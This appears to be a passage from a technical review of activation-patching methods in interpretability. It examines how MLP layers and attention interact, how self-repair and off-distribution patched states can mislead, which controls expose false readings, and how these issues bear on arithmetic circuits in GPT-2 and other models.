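The size of the interaction depends on how far the two runs are apart and how curved the model's later computation is between them. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the score as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to, and $z'$ the stream's value on the corrupted prompt. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. If $\Psi$ is smooth, integrating its mixed second derivative over that parallelogram gives

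$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,\Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

with the maximum taken over the same region. For a stream that is a single number, take $\Psi(z) = z^2$, whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. If the stream starts at 0 and the two changes are 2 and 3, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The four scores agree: 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12.

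The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the score are additive, for example because $\Psi$ is linear over the region. Neither condition is necessary, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that the computation between the runs is additive.

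#### The nonlinearities responsible

In a transformer, the curvature comes from the softmax in attention, the products inside attention, the normalisation steps and the MLP activation function.

The softmax can produce interactions of either sign. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens, and an MLP patch and a change of context each raise one token's attention score by 2. If that token starts 4 points behind, its attention weight is 0.018 with neither change, 0.119 with one and 0.5 with both. The interaction, which is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is 0.28, as in joint need. If the tokens start level, the weights are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982, and the interaction is −0.28, as in redundancy. The sign can therefore differ between prompts even when the head is the same.

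Normalisation can make the two sources interact even when no later head or neuron combines them. If an MLP patch directly adds 3 logits in isolation, and donor attention makes the divisor in the final normalisation 1.5 times as large, the patch adds only 2 logits with donor attention, so the interaction is −1 logit.

An MLP activation function can respond to a combination of inputs. Suppose the AND-gate neuron from the previous section is in a later layer and receives one input from the patched MLP layer and the other from attention. The interaction is then 0.5 if the neuron supports the right answer and −0.5 if the neuron opposes it.

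Attention also multiplies weights by values. If a later head gives a position a weight of 0.2 under the recipient pattern and 0.8 under the donor pattern, an MLP patch that raises the value there from 1 to 5 changes the head's output by 0.8 in one context and 3.2 in the other. This interaction of 2.4 doesn't require the softmax to recompute. The experimenter's choice of what to fix therefore determines which sources of interaction remain:

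| Fixed in each run after the patched layer | Possible sources of interaction in the logits |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs and MLP outputs | final normalisation |
| Attention outputs | normalisation and later MLP activation functions |
| Attention patterns | the above, and multiplication of patterns by values |
| Nothing | the above, and the softmax and query–key products in later heads |

Fixing more of the model can reduce the measured interaction without showing that the MLP layer and attention work independently in the ordinary model.

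### How large the interactions are in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured PIE, NIE and INT for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. In each corrupted prompt, three different names replaced the originals, so no name appeared twice. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, some heads detect the repeated name and S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it. Name mover heads then copy the other name to the output, while negative name movers counteract this copying.

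| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | induction, helps detect the repeat | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

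L9H9, head 9 in layer 9, is the most important head by denoising, but noising it reduces the model's performance by only 0.294 logits. The effect of L9H6 changes sign, because both restoring it in the corrupted run and corrupting it in the clean run help. These effects are averages, and they vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

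Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Noising moved four backup heads from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Of the nine heads that detect and locate the repeated name, denoising put only one in the top 26, while noising put all nine.

The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.996 across Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparisons. On IOI, the rankings nearly matched when the corrupted prompt came from symmetric token replacement, which made the interactions very small. But ranking heads by noising with that corruption would also have left all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. Choosing prompts to minimise the interaction can therefore hide the mechanism under study.

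All of these values are for attention heads. The proposition also covers MLP layers, but it doesn't determine the size or sign of their interactions, so the values can't be applied to MLP layers.

### Interactions between groups of components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend the analysis to any set of components $C$. Let $Y(C)$ now be the score on the clean prompt when every component in $C$ has its corrupted value, and $Y(\emptyset)$ the score with none replaced. Then

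$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

The cross-interaction xINT is the part of a joint effect that the effects of smaller sets do not explain. For a pair it is

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. In the joint-need example, removing the MLP contribution from the full donor combination reduces the effect by 2.5, removing attention's reduces it by 2.8, and removing both reduces it by 3.0. The cross-interaction is therefore 3.0 − (2.5 + 2.8) = −2.3. In the redundancy example, each removal alone reduces the effect by 0.2 and removing both reduces it by 3.0, so the cross-interaction is +2.6.

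Expanding every term quickly becomes impractical. The 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small alone have 4,083 cross-interactions, one for each set of two or more layers.

Treating many components as one group avoids most of these terms. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they knocked out all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

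Pairwise results also show why the sign of INT doesn't identify a mechanism. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers all have positive INT, but they interact differently with the S-inhibition heads. The detecting heads have negative cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads in all 36 pairs, so the two groups depend on each other to produce the right answer. The negative name movers have positive cross-interactions in all eight pairs, so they do less harm once an S-inhibition head is removed. Three of the backup heads with negative INT have almost no cross-interaction with the name movers, so negative INT doesn't show that they substitute for those heads.

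#### Measurements that include MLP layers

One set of cross-interactions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* concerns MLP layers, specifically the early MLPs of the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. It was measured on 1,000 prompt pairs, with the average logit of valid end years minus that of invalid ones as the score.

| Pair of MLP layers | Cross-interaction, mean ablation | Cross-interaction, resample ablation |
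|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.134 | 0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues described these layers mainly as a chain, in which later MLPs use the outputs of earlier ones. A chain gives negative interaction values, because ablating one layer already removes much of what the next contributes. MLP 2 does not fully fit this account, since it partly compensates for MLPs 1 and 3. Ablating MLP 1 alone has an effect of 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone has an effect of 0.517, but ablating both has an effect of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Scoring the layers one at a time would therefore understate their joint importance. However, these values measure interactions between MLP layers under free attention, not between an MLP layer and its attention context.

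*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares attention with MLP neurons more directly, in language models trained for medicine. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating selected heads and neurons together had about 24% less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, a shortfall of 1.806. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the examples above suggest a different reading, because ablating redundant parts together does more damage than the sum of ablating them separately. A shortfall would occur if the heads and neurons were both needed, or if the heads acted through the neurons. This was a single unreplicated measurement, and the interactions in the other models were at most 0.36 in size.

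### Should interaction be removed or reported?

Ameisen and colleagues remove sources of interaction from their attribution graphs so that contributions can be added together. They acknowledge that the resulting graphs can be "essentially useless" when the important computation happens in attention. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show why the model attended to B instead of A or C.

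Kamath and colleagues restore some of the missing explanation by decomposing attention scores. Before the softmax, a score is a product of the streams at the query and key positions. If $f_i$ are the features at the query position and $g_j$ those at the key position, then, leaving out bias and error terms,

$$\mathrm{score} = \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, g_j$$

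where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term depends on a pair of features, so the interaction becomes part of the explanation. On the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. Suppressing those features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The decomposition still doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax also makes the positions compete. The version Kamath and colleagues used also gives up linear attribution through MLP layers, so its results may apply only to the prompt at hand.

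Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting interactions, as is done in epidemiology. A large INT indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt and that ranking components one by one may miss part of the mechanism. Using only denoising scores would remove INT from the estimate, but also most of the heads that detect the repeated name. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) likewise proposes a circuit search that takes interactions into account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the IOI circuit is unusually easy to interpret, because its heads have distinct roles that earlier group knockouts had established. In a model whose functions are more spread out, INT could mix several relationships.

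The two positions are compatible for an MLP layer and its attention context if the experimenter reports all four values of $Y(m, A)$. Readers can then calculate the isolated effect, the donor-attention effect and the interaction. This takes only two more modified runs than measuring the isolated effect alone.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed number for each pair of inputs can miss or misrepresent how inputs work together, a problem that four scores do not solve. In their example, the output is 1 when an odd number of three random binary inputs are 1. Knowing only two of the inputs does not help predict the output, so some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero, even though the three inputs together determine the output. Other measures spread the three-way effect over the pairs, which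 makes it look like several pairwise effects.

Treating all of attention as one block can hide how different groups of heads change an MLP layer's effect. Suppose an MLP patch adds 1 logit when attention is held fixed, 3 when only one group of heads has donor values, 0 when only a second group does, and 1 when both do. The interaction with attention as a whole is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the first group strengthens the MLP layer's effect and the second cancels it.

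Aghilar and colleagues instead compare a component's contribution across many contexts. Its uniqueness is its smallest contribution in any context. Its redundancy is how far the contribution it makes alone exceeds that minimum, and its synergy is how far its largest contribution exceeds the one it makes alone. For the MLP patch in the example, these are 0, 1 and 2. In GPT-2 small, they tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. The name mover L10H0 contributed −0.235 alone but 0.783 in the context where it contributed most, so its synergy was 1.018. Another name mover, L9H6, had a synergy of 0.038 and a redundancy of 1.368. The number of combinations doubles with each additional component, so using this method on an MLP layer and its attention context requires either grouping the heads or testing only a sample of contexts.

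## False readings and the controls that expose them

A gap between an MLP layer's isolated and contextual effects can come from the experiment itself. Later components may compensate for the patch, the patched run may contain states that no prompt produces, and a method that searches for large effects may create one.

### Self-repair

In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of Chinchilla 7B one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In their examples, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew after they ablated an earlier attention layer. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. These responses were strongest after ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the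 lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablation and reached almost 100% at layer 23 of 32.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

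Part of the repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and no other responses,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

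If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often erase much less after an ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that responded varied between prompts.

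#### Is it really repair?

Reduced erasure doesn't require a mechanism for detecting damage. A neuron that always cancels 30% of a signal will cancel less when the signal is smaller. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. In each of their four models, they identified one or two MLP neurons that carried more than half of the true–false verdict. They varied the dose $\lambda$ of the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of later units. Within the natural range of doses, from 1 (unchanged) to −1 (the opposite prompt's value), most contributions followed a straight line:

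$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal in the unmodified model, and this opposition weakens as the signal does. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a bend.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which pass the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

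This is good evidence against an emergency switch in these units. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the units in the four larger models because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also studied only one task at one token position, so the results don't establish that the response of whole attention layers in Chinchilla has the same cause. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's study. One likely reason is that giving a neuron its value from the opposite prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

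#### What held attention hides

Suppose an MLP layer adds 2 logits to the right answer. A later head adds 1 logit only if that contribution is missing, and an MLP layer after the head cancels 30% of whatever support reaches it. Removing the first layer then has three different effects:

| Condition | First MLP layer | Later head | Later MLP layer | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.4 | – |
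| Ablation, everything free | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Ablation, attention outputs held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Ablation, later MLP output also held | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |

The free-attention result correctly describes the effect of removing the layer, but it understates what the layer contributes in the intact model. Holding attention fixed prevents the head from responding to the removal, but the later MLP layer can still erase less than it normally would. An isolated effect may therefore include some self-repair unless the experimenter also freezes the later MLP layers.

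A free-attention effect much smaller than the isolated effect is a reason to suspect self-repair. To check, the experimenter can record each later component's direct effect before and after the patch, then freeze those whose effects changed. Varying the patch's strength helps to distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scale, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. Zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could raise the right answer's logit purely through normalisation, even when the head supported that answer.

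### States the model never produces

A patched run can combine activations that never occur together on a real prompt. In the addition example, MLP layer 20 may write a vector computed for 11 plus 7 while a head in layer 21 still brings in the 25.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. They prove that some such swaps leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. If one coordinate stands for the MLP output and the other for its context, the region is a box only if every MLP output can occur in every context.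 That is unlikely in a model whose MLP layers respond to attention.

Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions moved states away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two class averages, reconstructing a state with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a learned subspace. They did not test whole-MLP patches, so how far those move states is unknown. A shift is harmless to many conclusions if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it is more serious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

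In one of their toy networks, such a pathway can make a patch appear successful. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second of three hidden units, while class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the output to A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit. When they move the patched vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the change disappears.

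An extended version of the network adds a context value that the patch does not touch. The patched input gives class A when this value is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. On natural inputs, no value below 1 produces C. An experimenter who compared patched runs at context values of 0.7 and 0.8 would find a strong interaction that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

None of the attention settings fully avoids states that mix the donor and recipient runs. Under held attention, the outputs of later heads don't reflect the patch. Under free attention they do, but the heads compute them from a mixed residual stream. Donor attention is consistent with the donor MLP output but may conflict with the recipient's embeddings and earlier MLP outputs. Copying the donor's residual stream at every position of one layer produces a natural state, because the rest of the computation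 is then identical to the donor run.

Copying states at only some positions can move the output past that of the donor run. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, copying the states of two words in Pythia-410m moved the output by 120.3% of the full difference between the prompts at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. This occurred in only one of seven models, but it shows that a recovery above 100% need not mean that the patched states contain everything relevant.

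Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states and testing the intervention in several contexts. For an MLP patch, one could compare the patched residual stream in later layers with residual streams from ordinary prompts, and look for neurons that become active only after the patch. They also trained a subspace intervention to stay closer to natural states, which reduced its distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 on a synthetic task with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

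### The MLP-in-the-middle illusion

Sometimes researchers patch one direction in an MLP layer's neuron activations instead of the whole layer. Let $u_r$ and $u_d$ be the recipient and donor activations, before the layer's output weights, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patch

$$u_{patched} = u_r + \big(v^{\top}u_d - v^{\top}u_r\big)\,v$$

gives the recipient the donor's value along $v$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer even when patching the whole layer does not.

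The construction combines a *disconnected* direction, whose value differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. In a simplified version of the paper's toy network with two neurons, the first copies the input and has an output weight of 0, and the second is always 0 and has an output weight of 2.

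| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor, or whole-layer patch | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first neuron to change the activation of the second, which neither prompt activates. This can happen in many ways in an MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer but a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so the output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations.

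Makelov and colleagues found a real example in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, on the IOI task. The layer lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that copy the answer. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen output, in this case the wrong name.

| Patch at the last token | Reduction in the logit difference |
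|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part that the output weights read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that the output weights ignore | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The learned direction worked by adding a position signal that changes where later heads attend, so freezing those heads' attention patterns should remove much of its effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP weights with random matrices, a direction trained in the same location had an even stronger effect. A trained direction that works is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned to carry the signal.

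Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME's weight changes closely resemble patches along a single direction. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer does not store the fact. This may explain why fact edits succeed regardless of causal tracing results, as Hase and colleagues found.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard substantiated cases as facts about how representations are arranged. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the learned direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that reliably removes about half of the logit difference is still significant, since several such components could together change the answer.

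Wu and colleagues also object that removing the ignored part can make a faithful direction look illusory. In the original three-neuron toy network, they patch the neuron that really carries the input, with a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5. The output is 5 with the whole direction but 1.8 without the ignored part. However, they do not rescale the remaining vector to length 1. Rescaling gives an output of 5 for both this direction and the illusory one, because a single output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes faithful directions from illusory ones.

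The whole-layer patch is the most useful control for finding out what the MLP layer normally contributes. In GPT-2 small, it shows that the layer's ordinary response to the change in prompt does not produce the learned direction's effect.

### Learned directions that exaggerate an effect

Patching along a learned direction can also inflate an effect that patching the whole state does produce. Suppose the change between two prompts is $(1, 0)$, and the score is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole change raises the score by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ raises it by 1.207, because this leaves out the perpendicular part of the change, which would lower the score by 0.207. A training objective that rewards larger effects favours such directions.

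*Whose Effect Is It?* compared the effect of learned directions with that of the whole state in the residual streams of six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Directions trained with DAS's usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (a site is one position at one layer). When directions were instead trained to match the whole-state effect, their effect was close to it.

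Freezing later attention patterns left whole-state patches with 90% of their summed effect and learned directions with 61%. It removed 58% of the amount by which the learned directions' effect exceeded the whole-state effect. At the 4,300 sites where only the learned direction had a significant positive effect, even allowing for help from one other position, freezing removed 75% of that effect. Attention patterns therefore account for more than half of the excess but less than half of the learned directions' total effect.

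In one film-review example, copying the whole state of a verb at layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the full difference between the prompts. Patching only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 when attention was free to change, but by 0.09 when the attention patterns were frozen. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched position, even where copying the whole state leaves their attention unchanged.

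The 0.90 figure comes from residual-stream states with only the attention patterns frozen, so information could still travel through the values. It therefore does not mean that held and free attention will usually agree for MLP patches. It does show why an experimenter should not compare a learned direction under free attention with a whole-layer patch under held attention, since the gap would reflect the training objective as well as the attention setting.

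### Controls, from cheapest to most expensive

These controls are most useful when repeated under every attention setting in the comparison. A control run only with free attention cannot show whether the gap between the isolated and contextual effects is unusual.

**A random-layer control** patches as many MLP layers as the experiment does, but chooses them at random and repeats the test with several random sets. This reuses the stored activations and needs only extra recipient runs. The random layers should come from similar depths to the chosen ones, and their outputs should differ between the prompts by a similar amount. If patching them produces the same gap between held and free attention, the gap isn't specific to the chosen layers. In one of Weng and colleagues' models, for example, random later layers did almost as well as the chosen ones.

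**A donor prompt with unrelated content** can serve as a control, but it requires new donor runs. In the addition example, the donor could be a sentence about the weather with the same number of tokens. An MLP output from that sentence contains no information about 11 plus 7, so if it raises 18 relative to 32 as much as the matched donor does, the original result probably reflects damage to the corrupted answer. A single donor can be misleading. McGrath and colleagues used 15 donors for each prompt and still found substantial variation between them. An unrelated donor may also create a more unnatural mixed state than a matched one, so a different result doesn't by itself prove that the matched patch transferred the intended information.

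**Exchanging donor and recipient to patch in both directions** can reveal an effect that exists in only one direction, which an average would hide. It roughly doubles the number of patched runs. In the film-review example from *Whose Effect Is It?*, the learned direction's average effect of 0.86 came almost entirely from pairs with a negative review as the donor. In one training run, its effect on the reversed pairs was only 0.03. A difference between the patching directions can also be a real interaction, so it calls for checking all four scores rather than rejecting the result automatically.

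With **a held-out prompt set**, the experimenter chooses the layers, heads or directions on one set of prompts and measures their effects on another. This requires writing new prompts and checking that the model answers them correctly. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS could overfit when its training data contained few names. But a method can exploit the same artificial pathway on every prompt. On a task about the attributes of entities such as cities, *Whose Effect Is It?* found that learned directions still exceeded the whole-state effect on held-out prompts in 223 of 224 cases where a larger effect was possible. A held-out set can therefore expose a result that depends on particular prompts, but detecting inflated effects still requires the whole-state or whole-layer patch.

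## Reading the comparison in arithmetic tasks

Studies of arithmetic often conclude that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and that MLP layers there compute the result. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the MLP layers depend on heads that read the operands, and that the MLP output contains information about the result that those heads did not already supply. Few experiments test both, and most do not hold attention fixed.

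### The greater-than circuit

In an early example, Hanna and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the total probability it assigned to valid end years minus the total for invalid ones. The score averaged 81.7%.

The first step in tracing the computation back from the logits was direct-path patching, using donor prompts with a start year ending in 01. It singled out MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head, head 1 in layer 9. This step isolates each component's direct effect on the logits, but it doesn't show where an MLP layer got the start year.

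Next they traced the inputs to those MLPs. They changed one earlier component's contribution to the input of MLP 11, let MLP 11 recompute, and passed only its new output to the logits. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. For MLP 10, they let the new output reach the logits both directly and through MLP 11. They repeated this for the other layers and found that MLP 9 depends on head 1 in layer 9, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. This second step separates what a head contributes through a chosen MLP layer from what it writes directly to the logits.

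To find out what the components do with the year, Hanna and colleagues projected their outputs onto the vocabulary. The heads attend to the start year and favour that same number, which would be a wrong answer. MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above it, and MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50. The comparison therefore supports a division of labour, since the heads supply 32 and the MLPs turn it into a preference for larger numbers. MLP 8 doesn't show the greater-than pattern, and it acts mainly through later MLPs:

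| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

These effects are all isolated, because later heads could not respond to the patch. This makes no difference for MLP 11, since no attention layer follows it, but MLPs 8 to 10 could also influence the queries of later heads at the last token. An ordinary patch of each layer, with attention free to change, would measure that response, and repeating the patch with donor attention would give the interaction.

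Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When they supplied the real start year only along the circuit's paths, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they supplied the 01 input on those paths and the real year everywhere else, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. Because this test changes heads and MLPs together, it confirms the circuit but does not separate their roles.

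The comparison also does not show that the MLPs calculate anything, because they could be looking up memorised lists of years that follow each start year. When given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts larger numbers, although a smaller number would be right. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

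### Prompts that share a result

A patch with different operands usually changes the result too, so a large effect could come from either change. Stolfo and colleagues separated the two with pairs of prompts that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operands has different outputs on the two prompts, but swapping the output of a component that encodes only the result, 32, should have no effect because that output is the same on both.

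The first measurements used ordinary pairs, in which the results differ. In GPT-J, three groups of components had large effects: the first MLP layer at the operands, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. When the measurements were repeated with the result fixed, the effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, while the attention effects kept much the same profile across layers, peaking at layer 13 in both cases.

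To quantify the change, they calculated the share of the summed effect of all MLP layers that came from the second half of the network at the last token. They measured each layer's effect as $\log(1 + \mathrm{IE})$, where IE is the layer's indirect effect.

| Model | Late MLPs' share, results differ | Late MLPs' share, result fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
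| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

Part of this fall comes from the score. Let $r$ be the donor's result and $r'$ the recipient's, and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

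When the donor and recipient have the same result $r$, the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. The formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}(x + 1/x - 2)$, where $x = P^*(r)/P(r)$. If a patch multiplies the probability of this shared result by 1.2, the effect is only 0.017. If the results differ, and the patch multiplies the probability of the donor's result by 1.2 and divides that of the recipient's by 1.2, the effect is 0.2.

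The cancellation shrinks small effects more than large ones, so it also changes the shares. For example, a model might have just two MLP layers, an early one that changes the probabilities by a factor of 3 and a late one that changes them by a factor of 1.2. The late layer's share would be 14.2% when the results differ and 3.1% when they are the same, although neither layer has become less influential.

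This problem affects two other findings less. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the measurements with differences in log probability, which don't cancel in this way, and reached the same conclusions. They also found that the most influential late MLPs were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but in layers 14 to 18 when they matched. For any one pair of prompts, the cancellation can't change how the layers rank, because a larger change in probability in either direction still gives a larger effect. The shift is therefore good evidence that layers 19 and 20 carry information about the result.

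That information may be only part of the result, such as its last digit or approximate size. Two prompts with the same sum share both, so a layer that encodes only one of them would pass the same test.

The late MLPs also do more than help output a number. Their share was only 8.7% when the model had to retrieve a number from a prompt saying how many of each of two things Paul has, and 4.2% for factual questions. Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most influential of layer 19's 4,096 output dimensions across tasks. Half of these were the same for sums written in digits and in words, but only 22% to 23% were also among the most influential for retrieval.

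#### What free attention leaves open

Stolfo and colleagues let everything after the patch recompute, so these are all contextual effects under free attention. The effect of attention layer 13 includes how later MLPs process the new operands, and the effect of MLP 19 includes any resulting changes in heads from layer 20 onwards. No run blocked the connection between the two, so the claim that the operands pass from attention layer 13 to MLP 19 rests on the order of the layers and on how differently their effects change when the result is held fixed.

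Two more runs would test this. In the first, the experimenter would swap attention outputs in layers 11 to 18 and freeze the later MLPs at the last token. If the operands affect the answer through those MLPs, most of the effect should disappear. In the second, the experimenter would patch MLP 19 or 20 and freeze later attention outputs, using both kinds of prompt pair. If the isolated effect is also smaller for pairs with the same result, later heads don't cause the drop. Repeating the patch with donor attention would then show whether the MLP output has a different effect when the heads bring in matching operands.

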